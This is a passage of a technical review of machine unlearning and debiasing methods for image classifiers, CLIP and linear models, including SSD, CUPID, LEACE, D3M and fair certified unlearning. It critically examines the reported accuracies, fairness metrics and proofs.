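For the ResNet-18, SSD uses $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$, so every selected weight shrinks to less than a tenth of its size. SSD does no further training. The table shows accuracy on the deleted subclass in percent. The last column shows results for a method that trains on random false labels, as SalUn does, but without selecting weights.

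| Deleted subclass | Network | Original | Retrained | SSD | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | ResNet-18 | 79.3 | 10.7 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Rocket | Vision Transformer | 94.5 | 22.3 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Sea | ResNet-18 | 96.3 | 91.5 | 75.4 | 46.8 |
| Sea | Vision Transformer | 99.2 | 95.1 | 97.1 | 21.4 |

A model trained without any pictures of the sea still puts more than 90% of them in the right superclass, probably because the other outdoor scenes there, such as plains and mountains, look similar. Rockets share a superclass with lawn mowers, tractors, streetcars and tanks, from which the model learns much less about rockets. The correct accuracy on a group after complete deletion therefore depends on the group, and can be far above zero. Foster and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which a model that can recognize other aircraft labels a Boeing as a mushroom, an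 error strange enough to reveal the deletion.

General unlearning methods can leave accuracy on the deleted group far from that of a retrained model. In the superclass model of Zhu and colleagues, accuracy on boys and girls was 88.2% after retraining, but 6.8% after gradient ascent (raising the loss on them), 66.3% after SalUn and 82.1% after L1-sparse. SCRUB reduced it to 0%, but accuracy on the retained pictures was also only 11.3%, so the whole model had failed. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the entanglement of boys and girls with the other people in the superclass. Reporting accuracy separately for the other subclasses of the same superclass, as *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) does, therefore helps reveal damage that would barely change an overall average.

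The comparison with Waterbirds is imperfect because a land background is a strong cue for "landbird", whereas a picture of the sea contains no strong cue for a different superclass. Waterbirds on land would therefore probably lose more accuracy than one would expect from their resemblance to other waterbirds.

### Forgetting a subgroup in CLIP

Since outsiders can't retrain CLIP, *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* proposes a method that needs only pictures of the unwanted subgroup and of similar subgroups to keep. To forget marmosets but not other monkeys, it has three stages:

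1. **Forgetting.** For each layer of the image network, compute the average squared gradient on the marmosets and divide it by the same quantity on the other monkeys. Fine-tune only the layers with the highest ratios, so that marmoset pictures no longer match the word "monkey".
2. **Reminding.** Fine-tune on the other monkeys, after altering their pictures slightly so that their feature statistics match those stored in CLIP from its original training. A running average keeps the weights near their old values.
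3. **Restoring.** Take a weighted average of the edited and original weights, to recover abilities unrelated to monkeys.

With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 0.0% on marmosets but only from 54.7% to 50.2% on other monkeys. Across ImageNet it fell from 59.8% to 54.5%. Gradient ascent also reduced marmoset accuracy to zero, but it reduced accuracy to 0.9% on other monkeys and 32.2% on ImageNet. Accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions, still dropped from 68.9% to 45.2%.

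The method can also separate pictures with the same label by style, which is closer to removing a group defined by label and attribute. The researchers trained CLIP on cars in several styles, then used the method to remove the sketches. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to 2.1% on the sketches and from 82.5% to 66.0% on cars in the other styles.

The restoring stage mixes the original and edited weights, and the proportions largely decide how much the model forgets. In a test of forgetting CIFAR-10 airplanes, a mixture close to the original weights scored 68.8% on the airplanes, barely below the 69.2% before unlearning. A mixture close to the edited weights scored 0%, but its ImageNet accuracy was only 1%. The paper's stated rule is to pick the mixture with the best accuracy on a small calibration set. If that set contains only retained pictures, the rule favours the original model, which has forgotten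 nothing. The reported results use a compromise between the two mixtures tested.

After the edit, a search for "monkey" no longer returns marmosets. Retraining without marmosets would probably cause less forgetting, since the model would still learn from other monkeys to recognise at least some marmosets as monkeys.

### Suppressing "young woman"

Haruna and colleagues studied a group that is itself one of the possible answers. CLIP turns each picture and each text prompt into a vector of length one, and the classifier returns the prompt whose vector has the largest inner product with the picture's. The four prompts were "a photo of a young woman" and the equivalents for young men, old women and old men. The team tested on 19,962 CelebA pictures, just over half of them of young women, and suppressed that answer in three ways:

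- **Prompt erasure** replaces the vector for "young woman" with zeros. Its score is then always zero, so any prompt with a positive score beats it.
- **Prompt reweighting** first adds part of the "young woman" vector to each other prompt, with larger parts for more similar prompts, and then sets it to zero.
- **The refusal vector** is the direction $v$ from the average picture of the other groups to the average picture of a young woman. The method subtracts whatever lies along $v$ from every picture and prompt.

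The experiment changes neither CLIP's weights nor its training records, so it tests the effect of removing one of the classifier's possible answers rather than removing training data.

The results below are for ViT-B/32, one version of CLIP. The accuracies, in percent, are calculated from the averages, gaps and changes that Haruna and colleagues report.

| | Original | Prompt erasure | Prompt reweighting | Refusal vector |
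|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 |
| Young men | 92.4 | 93.3 | 78.3 | 62.6 |
| Old women | 25.8 | 97.0 | 95.8 | 25.9 |
| Old men | 45.4 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 11.0 |
| Parity gap | 73.0 | 97.0 | 95.8 | 53.4 |
| Redistribution score | n/a | 24.0 | 37.6 | 21.5 |

The parity gap here is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest. The redistribution score is the average size of the change in accuracy over the retained groups. With $K$ groups and forgotten group $t$,

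$$\text{RS}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq t}\lvert\Delta\text{Acc}_k\rvert.$$

### Did the bias move to old women?

Accuracy on photographs of old women rose 71 points because the deletion corrected labels that had been wrong. Setting one prompt to zero can change the label only of pictures that previously got that prompt, so the original classifier must have labelled 71% of the old women "young woman", with "old woman" as its second choice. The other two versions of CLIP show the same pattern, with rises of 61 and 66 points. Haruna and colleagues instead interpret the 71-point rise as accuracy that moved from young women to old women, and call this bias redistribution.

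For the same reason, prompt erasure can't lower any retained group's accuracy. It still gets a redistribution score of 24.0, because the score counts improvements and losses alike. If only losses count, the average is 0 for prompt erasure, 4.7 for prompt reweighting and 21.4 for the refusal vector. This reverses the ranking, since the refusal vector has the best redistribution score of the three but lowers the retained groups' accuracy the most.

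The parity gap has a similar problem because it includes the forgotten group. Once accuracy on young women is zero, as intended, the gap equals the highest accuracy of any other group. Accuracy on young men was already 92.4%, so prompt erasure was bound to raise the gap above its original 73.0 points. Among the three retained groups, the gap narrows from 66.7 points to 51.5 with prompt erasure and 21.6 with prompt reweighting. It also narrows to 51.6 with the refusal vector, but only because accuracy on men falls so far.

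The harm falls on the young women, who now all get a wrong label. The share of their photographs labelled "old woman" would measure this harm directly, but Haruna and colleagues show one such photograph without reporting the share. The share is probably large, because the classifier rarely confuses the sexes. After prompt erasure, it labelled only 3% of old women as men.

They explain the direction of the change with the cosine similarity between the groups' average picture vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

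| Pair | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Young women and old women | 0.945 |
| Young men and old men | 0.935 |
| Young women and young men | 0.885 |
| Old women and old men | 0.878 |

CLIP treats pictures of people of the same sex as more similar than pictures of people of the same age, so its second choice for a picture of a young woman is probably "old woman". This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because the classifier compares pictures with prompts, not with other pictures. Counting which prompt scores second-highest for each picture would show exactly how often this happens.

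### Why a stronger projection undoes itself

Haruna and colleagues also varied the strength $\lambda$ of the refusal vector from 0 to 3. Forgetting peaked at $\lambda=1$, and beyond that the model moved back towards its original behaviour, which they call paradoxical. Simple algebra explains it if they applied the same change to pictures and prompts at every strength, as their description of the method suggests. Each vector $x$ becomes $(I-\lambda vv^\top)x$, so the inner product of a picture $x$ and a prompt $w$ becomes

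$$x^\top(I-\lambda vv^\top)^2w=x^\top\big(I-\lambda(2-\lambda)vv^\top\big)w.$$

The edit removes a fraction $\lambda(2-\lambda)$ of the part of the inner product along $v$. This fraction is 0 at $\lambda=0$, 1 at $\lambda=1$ and 0 again at $\lambda=2$, where the edit reflects every picture and prompt embedding across the same hyperplane and so leaves all inner products unchanged. Strengths of 0.5 and 1.5 give the same classifier. At $\lambda=3$ the edit multiplies the part along $v$ by four, which makes the direction more important than it was before the edit. The sweep therefore reflects a property of the formula and provides little information about CLIP.

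### Can a linear edit erase a group?

With the refusal vector, the classifier was still 64.3% accurate on young women. Haruna and colleagues conclude that perfect erasure is geometrically impossible here, because the average picture of a young woman and the average picture of everyone else have a cosine similarity of 0.929. They argue that perfect linear erasure requires these averages to be at right angles (a cosine similarity of 0), citing *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023).

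Belrose and colleagues prove a different condition. Let $X$ be a picture's vector and $Z$ its group, and edit the vector to $PX+b$. Linear classifiers can then predict $Z$ no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0,$$

where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ holds the covariances between the vector's entries and group membership. With two groups, this is the same as giving both groups the same average vector. The edit only has to remove the difference between the averages, $\mu_f-\mu_r$, and the angle between them doesn't matter. That angle also depends on where the zero point lies. Subtracting the overall average from every picture would change the cosine from 0.929 to −1 while leaving $\mu_f-\mu_r$ as it was.

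The refusal vector points along $\mu_f-\mu_r$, so removing the component along it from each picture's vector meets the condition exactly for the pictures used to calculate the averages. Belrose and colleagues make this point about an earlier method that used the same projection. Rescaling the vectors to length one afterwards, as Haruna and colleagues do, can bring back a small difference between the averages.

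The 64.3% is compatible with successful erasure because the guarantee covers average scores, not which prompt scores highest. A classifier that labelled everyone "young woman" would be 100% accurate on young women without distinguishing them from anyone else. Judging erasure would require comparing how often young women and other people get that label. The projection also equalises young women's average scores only with those of the other three groups combined, so differences from any one of those groups can remain.

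LEACE is the linear edit that meets the condition while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove a person's sex from the vectors that BERT, a language model, produces for short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict the sex no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. After linear erasure, a nonlinear classifier may still recover the information, and the guarantee doesn't necessarily hold for new data.

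Erasing an attribute also becomes harder when it is linked to the label. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that a linear edit can't hide such an attribute both overall and within each label while keeping the label linearly readable. Waterbirds shows why. Waterbirds make up a share $\pi_1=0.85$ of the pictures on water and $\pi_0=0.02$ of those on land. Suppose the background is hidden within each label, so that all waterbirds have the average vector $m_1$ and all landbirds $m_0$, whatever the background. Hiding it overall as well requires

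$$\pi_1m_1+(1-\pi_1)m_0=\pi_0m_1+(1-\pi_0)m_0,$$

which simplifies to $(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0)=0$. Since $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ differ, $m_1$ must equal $m_0$, and a linear classifier can no longer tell waterbirds from landbirds.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on four image models and 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. With all four models, a classifier could still detect the erased attribute among pictures with the same label. Their variant removes the difference within each label instead, which keeps label predictions more accurate, especially when the two attributes are strongly linked. However, anyone who knows the label can still use it to guess the attribute.

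## Removing a spurious association instead of a set of records

An organisation can also delete records to repair a model, even if nobody has asked it to. In Waterbirds, the 3,498 pictures of landbirds on land are probably the main reason a classifier associates land backgrounds with landbirds. If the organisation can find the pictures that contribute most to this association and remove their influence, worst-group accuracy should rise. This is one form of what Lu and Ji call association unlearning.

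*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports early attempts to remove a shortcut that networks had learned from a small number of training examples. Training the networks further without those examples, for as many passes as the original training, left the shortcut about as strong as before on all three datasets. An edit based on influence functions, which later methods also use, did no better.

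### Fast Model Debiasing

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training record counted slightly more or less. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, used it to find the records that make a model biased. They first measure the bias with pairs of examples. Each pair contains an example $c_i$ and a counterfactual $\bar c_i$, ideally the same example with a different attribute value. With $m$ pairs, the bias is the average difference in the predicted probability of a label $y$:

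$$B(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big|\,p_y(c_i;\theta)-p_y(\bar c_i;\theta)\,\big|.$$

Removing training record $z_k$ would change this bias by about

$$\frac1n\,\nabla B(\theta_o)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_o;z_k),$$

where $n$ is the number of training records and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying the record's gradient by $H^{-1}/n$ estimates how far the weights would move without that record, and $\nabla B$ converts the movement into a change in bias. If the result is negative, the record makes the model more biased. The method ranks all the records this way and moves the weights to where they would roughly be without the worst ones.

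The calculation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which shifts smoothly as the data change. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) points out that this assumption fails for deep networks, so influence functions for a whole network are unreliable. Chen and colleagues change only the final layer of their image classifier, where the assumption is much more likely to hold.

They also offer a version that doesn't need the training set:

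$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_o+\sum_i H^{-1}\big(\nabla\ell(\theta_o;c_i)-\nabla\ell(\theta_o;\bar c_i)\big).$$

This step raises the loss on examples that fit the shortcut and lowers it on their counterfactuals. It removes no training record, so it would not satisfy a request for erasure, and it is closer to a short fine-tuning of the final layer on balanced data. On a simple task with coloured digits, removing the influence of actual training records raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.7% in 37 seconds. Using pairs from outside the training set raised it to 90.4% in 0.06 seconds, so the repair did not require deletion on this task.

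On CelebA, the version with outside pairs raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour from 47.4% to 87.2% in about three minutes, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.4%. Group-DRO took eight hours to reach 84.4% on the worst group. CelebA has no true counterfactuals, so Chen and colleagues paired each face with one of the other sex that had the same hair label and similar other attributes. The faces for these pairs came from the test set, which gives their method an advantage, and a large one if the same faces were also used to compute the final score.

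### Changing a record's weight instead of deleting it

A deletion request requires removing a record's influence entirely, but a repair can remove only part of it. In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that all-or-nothing removal overcorrects. They trained a linear model on the Adult income data, then retrained it without each record in turn. A removal's effect on fairness was almost unrelated to its effect on test loss (rank correlation −0.11). About half of the records made the model less fair, most of them only slightly. Removing the worst 20% treats borderline records like the most harmful ones and leaves many harmful records untouched.

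Their alternative gives each record a weight $\epsilon_i$, where −1 removes the record, 0 leaves it alone and a positive value makes it count more. Let $a_i$ be the estimated change in unfairness from removing record $i$, and $u_i$ the estimated change in validation loss. The weights solve

$$\min_\epsilon\;-\sum_i\epsilon_i a_i+\lambda\sum_i\epsilon_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\epsilon_i a_i\le\Delta,\quad\sum_i\epsilon_i u_i\ge 0.$$

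Here $\Delta$ is the model's current unfairness, so the first constraint keeps the correction from creating the opposite bias. The second keeps the estimated validation loss from rising. When neither constraint binds, the solution is $\epsilon_i=a_i/2\lambda$, so each record's weight changes in proportion to its effect.

Qiao, Ding and colleagues added these weights to nine unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and SCRUB, and tested them with logistic regression and a small neural network. The weighted versions were fairer than the all-or-nothing versions on all four datasets, and usually more accurate. But the all-or-nothing versions chose records by fairness alone, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from the second constraint rather than the softer weights. The main fairness measure was demographic parity, so the results provide little evidence about worst-group accuracy.

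### Three kinds of bias, and a misleading success

Aylapuram and colleagues compared Fast Model Debiasing with general unlearning methods on three kinds of bias. In CUB-200, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, some species appear mostly at a distance. The researchers estimated distance from the size of the box around each bird and used the most distant third as the forget set. In CIFAR-10, the forget set was the bird images with an 8-by-8-pixel red square in the top left corner. In CelebA, the task was to recognise smiles, which are more common among the women in the training set.

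Each cell below gives test accuracy in percent, then the percentage by which the demographic parity gap shrank. A negative number means the gap grew. LoRA trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed.

| Method | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.7 / n/a | 85.5 / n/a | 94.2 / n/a |
| Plain retraining | 63.0 / 94.5 | 75.7 / 83.3 | 92.3 / −29.6 |
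| Gradient ascent | 64.4 / 93.8 | 78.3 / −9.5 | 50.9 / 97.4 |
| LoRA | 57.5 / 88.5 | 79.0 / 30.3 | 88.3 / −11.8 |
| SCRUB | 45.7 / 91.9 | 84.7 / 22.1 | 91.0 / 57.6 |
| Fast Model Debiasing | 65.1 / 94.9 | 80.4 / −34.7 | n/a |

Aylapuram and colleagues describe the accuracy losses overall as minimal, but the model with the 97.4% improvement they highlight on CelebA is right only 50.9% of the time on a yes-or-no question. A classifier that gave everyone the same answer would have no parity gap. Gradient ascent still gets the best combined score on CelebA because the score gives forgetting, privacy and speed four times the weight of accuracy or fairness.

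The CUB-200 repair lowers test accuracy by 13 to 33 points. Deleting every picture of a distant bird removes a whole group from the training data, and the retrained model correctly labels only 17.7% of the deleted pictures.

The CIFAR-10 result is odd because the retrained model labels only 14.1% of the patched birds correctly, even though its training data still included the half of the birds without a patch. Its test accuracy also fell by 9.8 points, which is close to the tenth of the standard test set that birds make up, so it may have stopped recognising birds. Fast Model Debiasing widened the gap on this dataset. Aylapuram and colleagues explain that they had masked the patch on birds without adding it to anything else, so the absence of a patch became a new shortcut.

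They report no worst-group accuracies. This omission matters because SCRUB, on CelebA, shrank the parity gap by 57.6% but increased the gap in error rates between women and men by 71%.

### Choosing which records to leave out

Another approach is to delete the harmful records and retrain. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, predict a model's output directly from its training set. For a validation example $z$ and a training set $D$, they approximate the log-odds of the correct label by a sum:

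$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx\sum_{i\in D}\tau(z)_i.$$

The coefficient $\tau(z)_i$ estimates how much training record $i$ helps on $z$. Averaging it over the validation examples from group $g$ gives $\tau(g)_i$. The score for each record then gives more weight to groups with a high loss $\ell_g$:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}.$$

D3M removes every record with a negative score and retrains. It needs group labels for the validation set but not for the training set. A variant, Auto-D3M, needs neither, because it looks for validation examples that depend on unusual parts of the training data and treats them as a group. These are the worst-group accuracies in percent:

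| Dataset | Standard training | D3M | Auto-D3M | Subsampling to equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour | 45.9 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| CelebA, age | 56.7 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 68.5 |
| Waterbirds | 57.9 | 87.2 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| MultiNLI | 67.2 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 67.8 |

Subsampling comes close to Jain and colleagues' method on hair colour and Waterbirds, but it discards far more data. On the age task it has to remove 30,000 records, while their method gets a better result by removing about 10,000. Many of the pictures in the worst-scoring subgroups also have wrong labels, such as people with platinum blond hair labelled as grey-haired, so some of the improvement may come from cleaning the data.

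Calculating the scores takes a lot of computation because Jain and colleagues use TRAK with gradients from 100 models, each trained on half of the data. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds large errors in TRAK's approximations but concludes that it reliably separates records with a large influence from those with a small one, which is most of what D3M needs.

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, offer a reason why so few deletions can be enough. They drew a line through the middle of 100 CIFAR-10 images from one class. If the images were the easiest for a network to learn, it hardly used the line, but if they were the hardest, it relied on the line heavily and misclassified other objects with a line through them as that class. A shortcut reduces the training loss most where the object is hard to recognise, so they prune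 those images.

In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) reweight records and retrain only the final layer. Their worst-group accuracy is 92.9% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA, compared with 74.9% and 46.9% for standard training, though average accuracy is somewhat lower. The best weights varied widely even within a group, so a rule based only on group sizes can't reproduce them. When they mislabelled up to 40% of the records, the method assigned almost no weight to the mislabelled members of small groups, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly.

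### Finding the records without group labels

An image can receive a high difficulty score because its background is rare, even when the bird is easy to recognize. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found that a standard difficulty score changed markedly when they removed the background. Training on the easiest tenth of Waterbirds, as ranked by that score, gave a worst-group accuracy of only 39.9%.

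The method therefore trains two networks. The first concentrates on pictures with a low loss, so it mostly learns the background. The second trains with the first one's predictions added to its own, so it learns what the background can't explain, and its loss measures how hard the bird is to recognise. A model trained on the tenth of Waterbirds chosen this way, about 480 pictures, had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, against 81.2% for training on the full set with balanced classes. A random tenth balanced with the true group labels did about as well, at 92.7%, so the method's main achievement on Waterbirds is finding the groups without labels.

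Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses a simpler signal from a fully trained model. Such a model applies a shared rule to pictures that match the shortcut but learns each of the others separately, so its predictions on those others are fragile. Kumar applies the same fixed change to every picture and flags the ones whose predictions flip. Using the flagged pictures to rebalance training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when true group labels were used.

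These methods mostly discard or downweight common pictures and keep the rare ones, so they help less when privacy requests have removed the rare ones.

### When forgetting a class removes the shortcut

In shortcut unlearning, weakening the shortcut is a failure, because the aim was to forget a class. Kwon and colleagues studied this failure by applying gradient ascent to one class of a biased model and tracking the loss on common and rare images. For waterbirds, the common images would show them on water and the rare ones on land.

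The network had learned the common pictures first but forgot them slowly. The loss on the rare pictures rose much higher, then dropped sharply as the model became better at recognising them again. Kwon and colleagues infer that gradient ascent was erasing the background cue, which had caused errors on the rare pictures. They also trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the model's frozen features, and its accuracy dropped clearly after unlearning. This supports the claim that the cue was erased, but it doesn't show that the model kept what it had learned about the birds themselves. Gradient ascent could have damaged both, and a matching test for the class would check this.

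The reported accuracies also help to test the two claims. On the Waterbirds training set, gradient ascent left 36.4% accuracy on one kind of picture, 7.2% on the other and 35.0% on the whole class. The first kind must therefore make up about 95% of the class, so the common pictures were indeed harder to forget. But the rare pictures may have recovered only part of an earlier loss, since their accuracy was still so low and the tables have no row for the original model.

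Kwon and colleagues report a 99.5 to 0.5 ratio of common to rare pictures in all three of their training sets, but by the same calculation, the Waterbirds figures fit the dataset's usual ratio of 95 to 5.

The same mechanism strengthens the shortcut when most of the deleted records come from the rare group. Raising the loss on waterbirds on land pushes the model towards predicting "landbird", much as SalUn's false labels did.

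### The three steps of CUPID

Kwon and colleagues designed CUPID to forget the class itself. It starts from the original weights $\theta_o$ and uses only the forget set.

1. **Split the forget set by sharpness.** For each picture, take a small step of length $\eta$ in the direction that increases its loss fastest, and record the increase:
$$\omega(x)=L\!\left(\theta_o+\eta\frac{\nabla L(\theta_o,x)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta_o,x)\rVert},\,x\right)-L(\theta_o,x).$$
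The 5% of pictures with the largest increase form the "causal" set, which should contain most of the pictures that the model can't classify by the shortcut.

2. **Mask the parameters.** Estimate how much the loss on the causal set depends on each weight, and select the top half:
$$m_i=1\ \text{ if }\ \tfrac12\,\theta_{o,i}^2\;\mathbb E_{\text{causal}}[H_{ii}]\ge\tau_p,\ \text{ otherwise }0.$$

3. **Route the gradients.** Let $g_f$ be the average gradient on the whole forget set and $g_c$ the average on the causal set. Split $g_f$ into a part along $g_c$ and a remainder, then send each part to its own weights:
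$$g_{\text{proj}}=\frac{g_f\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c,\qquad g_{\text{bias}}=g_f-g_{\text{proj}},$$
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\big[\omega\,g_{\text{proj}}\odot m+g_{\text{bias}}\odot(1-m)\big].$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication weight by weight, and the plus sign means that both parts raise the loss. Kwon and colleagues use a step of 0.001, so $\omega(x)$ is approximately $\eta\lVert\nabla L\rVert$ unless the gradient is tiny, and it mainly measures the size of a picture's gradient. The causal set is also far from pure. If only 0.5% of a class contradicts the shortcut, those pictures can make up at most a tenth of the top 5%. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the additional pictures make the gradient more stable.

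### How well CUPID works

Kwon and colleagues tested the methods on Waterbirds, on BAR (people doing things in typical places) and on a biased version of NICO++ (animals in typical surroundings). Each cell gives test accuracy on the forgotten class (lower is better), then on the retained classes. DELETE is a recent method that trains the model to produce outputs different from its original ones on the forget set.

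| Method | Waterbirds | BAR | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 93.8 | 0.0 / 77.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 23.5 / 99.3 | 30.3 / 90.6 | 28.0 / 75.0 |
| Random false labels | 9.3 / 100.0 | 36.4 / 90.8 | 25.6 / 75.6 |
| DELETE | 8.7 / 100.0 | 34.4 / 92.5 | 23.0 / 76.7 |
| CUPID | 6.0 / 100.0 | 3.8 / 88.2 | 8.3 / 73.6 |

The Waterbirds column means little because the dataset has only two classes. A model that always predicts "landbird" scores as having perfectly forgotten waterbirds on every accuracy measure in the experiment, and the retrained model does this because it was trained on only one class. Raising one constant in the final layer would have the same effect without removing anything from the features. The differences between methods are also small. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 332 pictures from the forgotten class, of which CUPID still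 classifies 20 correctly and DELETE 29. CUPID's 20 are all of the same kind, so its accuracy on that kind is still 12.0%.

On BAR and NICO++, which have more classes, CUPID's lead is much larger, but its retained accuracy is about five points lower than retraining's on both. Kwon and colleagues describe the test sets as half common and half rare pictures, but most of the BAR and NICO++ results fit a mix of 99.5% common and 0.5% rare. The figures for the forgotten class therefore provide little information about the rare pictures.

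Every method also ran for a single pass at the same low learning rate. After SalUn, the model still had 54.0% accuracy on the forgotten class in BAR, perhaps only because SalUn ran for too few steps. A fairer comparison would run each method until it reached the same retained accuracy.

When Kwon and colleagues added CUPID's steps one at a time on the Waterbirds training set, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 35.0% to 20.4%, then 14.6% and finally 6.9%. Two rows of their results table contain an error, because the highest subgroup accuracy they list (14.6% and 12.8%) is below the average for the whole class. In a separate run without the factor $\omega$, test accuracy on the forgotten class was 17.8%, compared with 6.0% when it was included, and this was worse than training on random false labels. Because $\omega$ changes both the size and the direction of the update, part of CUPID's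 advantage may come from taking larger steps.

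## Fairness-aware deletion for tabular records, hospital data and vision-language models

MIU and reweighting protect a group by trying to keep the model as it was. Another approach optimises a fairness measure during deletion. Most such measures compare groups with each other, not each group's accuracy before and after deletion, so the resulting model can be fairer than the original or worse for every group.

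### A fairness penalty in a linear model

Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, worked with logistic regression on tables of personal records. Each record has features $x_i$, a yes-or-no label $y_i$ and one of two races, $a$ or $b$. The model scores a record by the weighted sum $\theta\cdot x_i$, and training minimises

$$L(\theta;D)=\frac1n\sum_i\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\gamma F(\theta;D).$$

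The first term is the logistic loss, the second keeps the weights small, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the fairness penalty

$$F(\theta;D)=\Big(\frac{1}{n_an_b}\sum_{i\in a}\sum_{j\in b}\mathbb 1[y_i=y_j]\,(\theta\cdot x_i-\theta\cdot x_j)\Big)^2.$$

The penalty compares the scores of people who have the same label but different races. It is meant to produce equalised odds, meaning equal rates of "yes" predictions for both races among people with the same true label.

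The double sum simplifies. If $\bar x_{a,y}$ is the average feature vector of people with race $a$ and label $y$, and $n_{a,y}$ is their number, then

$$F(\theta;D)=(v\cdot\theta)^2,\qquad v=\sum_{y}\frac{n_{a,y}\,n_{b,y}}{n_an_b}\,(\bar x_{a,y}-\bar x_{b,y}).$$

The penalty adds the gaps for the two labels before squaring, so they can cancel. A model that scores race $a$ too high among people labelled yes and too low among people labelled no may receive no penalty, although it violates equalised odds for both labels. The penalty also compares average scores, while equalised odds depends on how many people score above the threshold.

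### Updating the model after a deletion

Earlier efficient methods for linear models need a loss with a separate term for each record. The full gradient is zero at the original optimum $\theta_o$, so the gradient on the retained set is minus the contribution of the deleted records, which is quick to compute. The fairness penalty doesn't have separate terms because it pairs each record with all the people of the other race who have the same label. Deleting one record changes $v$, which changes the penalty on everybody else.

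Oesterling and colleagues therefore work out the extra terms and include them in the update. Written compactly, it is an ordinary Newton step on the retained set,

$$\theta_u=\theta_o-H_r^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta_o;D_r),$$

where $H_r$ contains the second derivatives of $L$ on the retained set. A Newton step replaces the objective with a quadratic approximation and jumps to its minimum. Since $F$ is already quadratic in $\theta$, the step handles the penalty exactly, and any error comes from the logistic loss. Oesterling and colleagues precompute sums over all pairs of records, but the formula for $v$ shows that four averages and four counts would do.

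### What the proofs cover

The method aims for certified deletion, meaning that nobody could reliably tell the updated model from a retrained one. For any set of possible models, the probability that the update produces a model in the set must be at most $e^\epsilon$ times the probability that retraining does, plus a small $\delta$, and the same bound must hold with the update and retraining swapped. To achieve this, Oesterling and colleagues add a random linear term to the training objective. This noise has to mask any gradient that remains on the retained set after the update, since an exactly retrained model would leave none.

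When all $m$ deletions come from race $a$, they prove that this remaining gradient, summed over the records, is at most

$$\frac{\psi}{\lambda^2(n-m)}\Big(2mg+8\lVert\theta_o\rVert\,(n-m)\,\frac{m^2}{n_a^2}\Big)^2.$$

The proof assumes that no feature vector is longer than 1, that the gradient of the loss on one record never exceeds $g$, and that the second derivative of the loss changes at a rate of at most $\psi$. For the logistic loss, $g=1$ and $\psi=1/4$.

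This bound is too loose to be useful when $\lambda$ is small. On Adult, the income dataset, Oesterling and colleagues used $\lambda=0.0001$, and the bound for a single deletion exceeds 2,000, while skipping the update would leave a gradient of only about 2. They therefore also calculate a tighter bound from the data and use the lower of the two.

Skewed requests make the bound worse, because its second term grows with the square of the share that race $a$ loses. To keep the bound small, Oesterling and colleagues need races of similar size and a number of deletions that grows no faster than $\sqrt n$. For a dataset the size of Adult, $\sqrt n$ is about 221 records, or less than half a percent of the data. Their experiments delete more, between 1% and 20%.

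They also prove that, if the data are not too concentrated in one region of the feature space, the updated model's equalised odds gap exceeds the gap after fair retraining by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. The bound is relative to fair retraining, not the original model, so if a race has almost disappeared from the data and fair retraining itself becomes less fair, the theorem allows the update to become less fair too.

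Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, argue that every method based on a single Newton step handles skewed deletions poorly. Such deletions move the retrained model further from the original, where the quadratic approximation is less accurate. The certified distance between the updated and retrained models therefore grows, and the added noise must grow in proportion. When they applied such a method to a small image network on CIFAR-10, it fell further behind retraining as the deletions became more skewed. They instead take several Newton steps and limit the length of each. If a step lowers the loss much less than the approximation predicted, the method rejects it and tries a shorter one. This should work well for logistic regression, which has a single optimum, so repeated steps would eventually reach the retrained model.

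### Deleting minority or majority records

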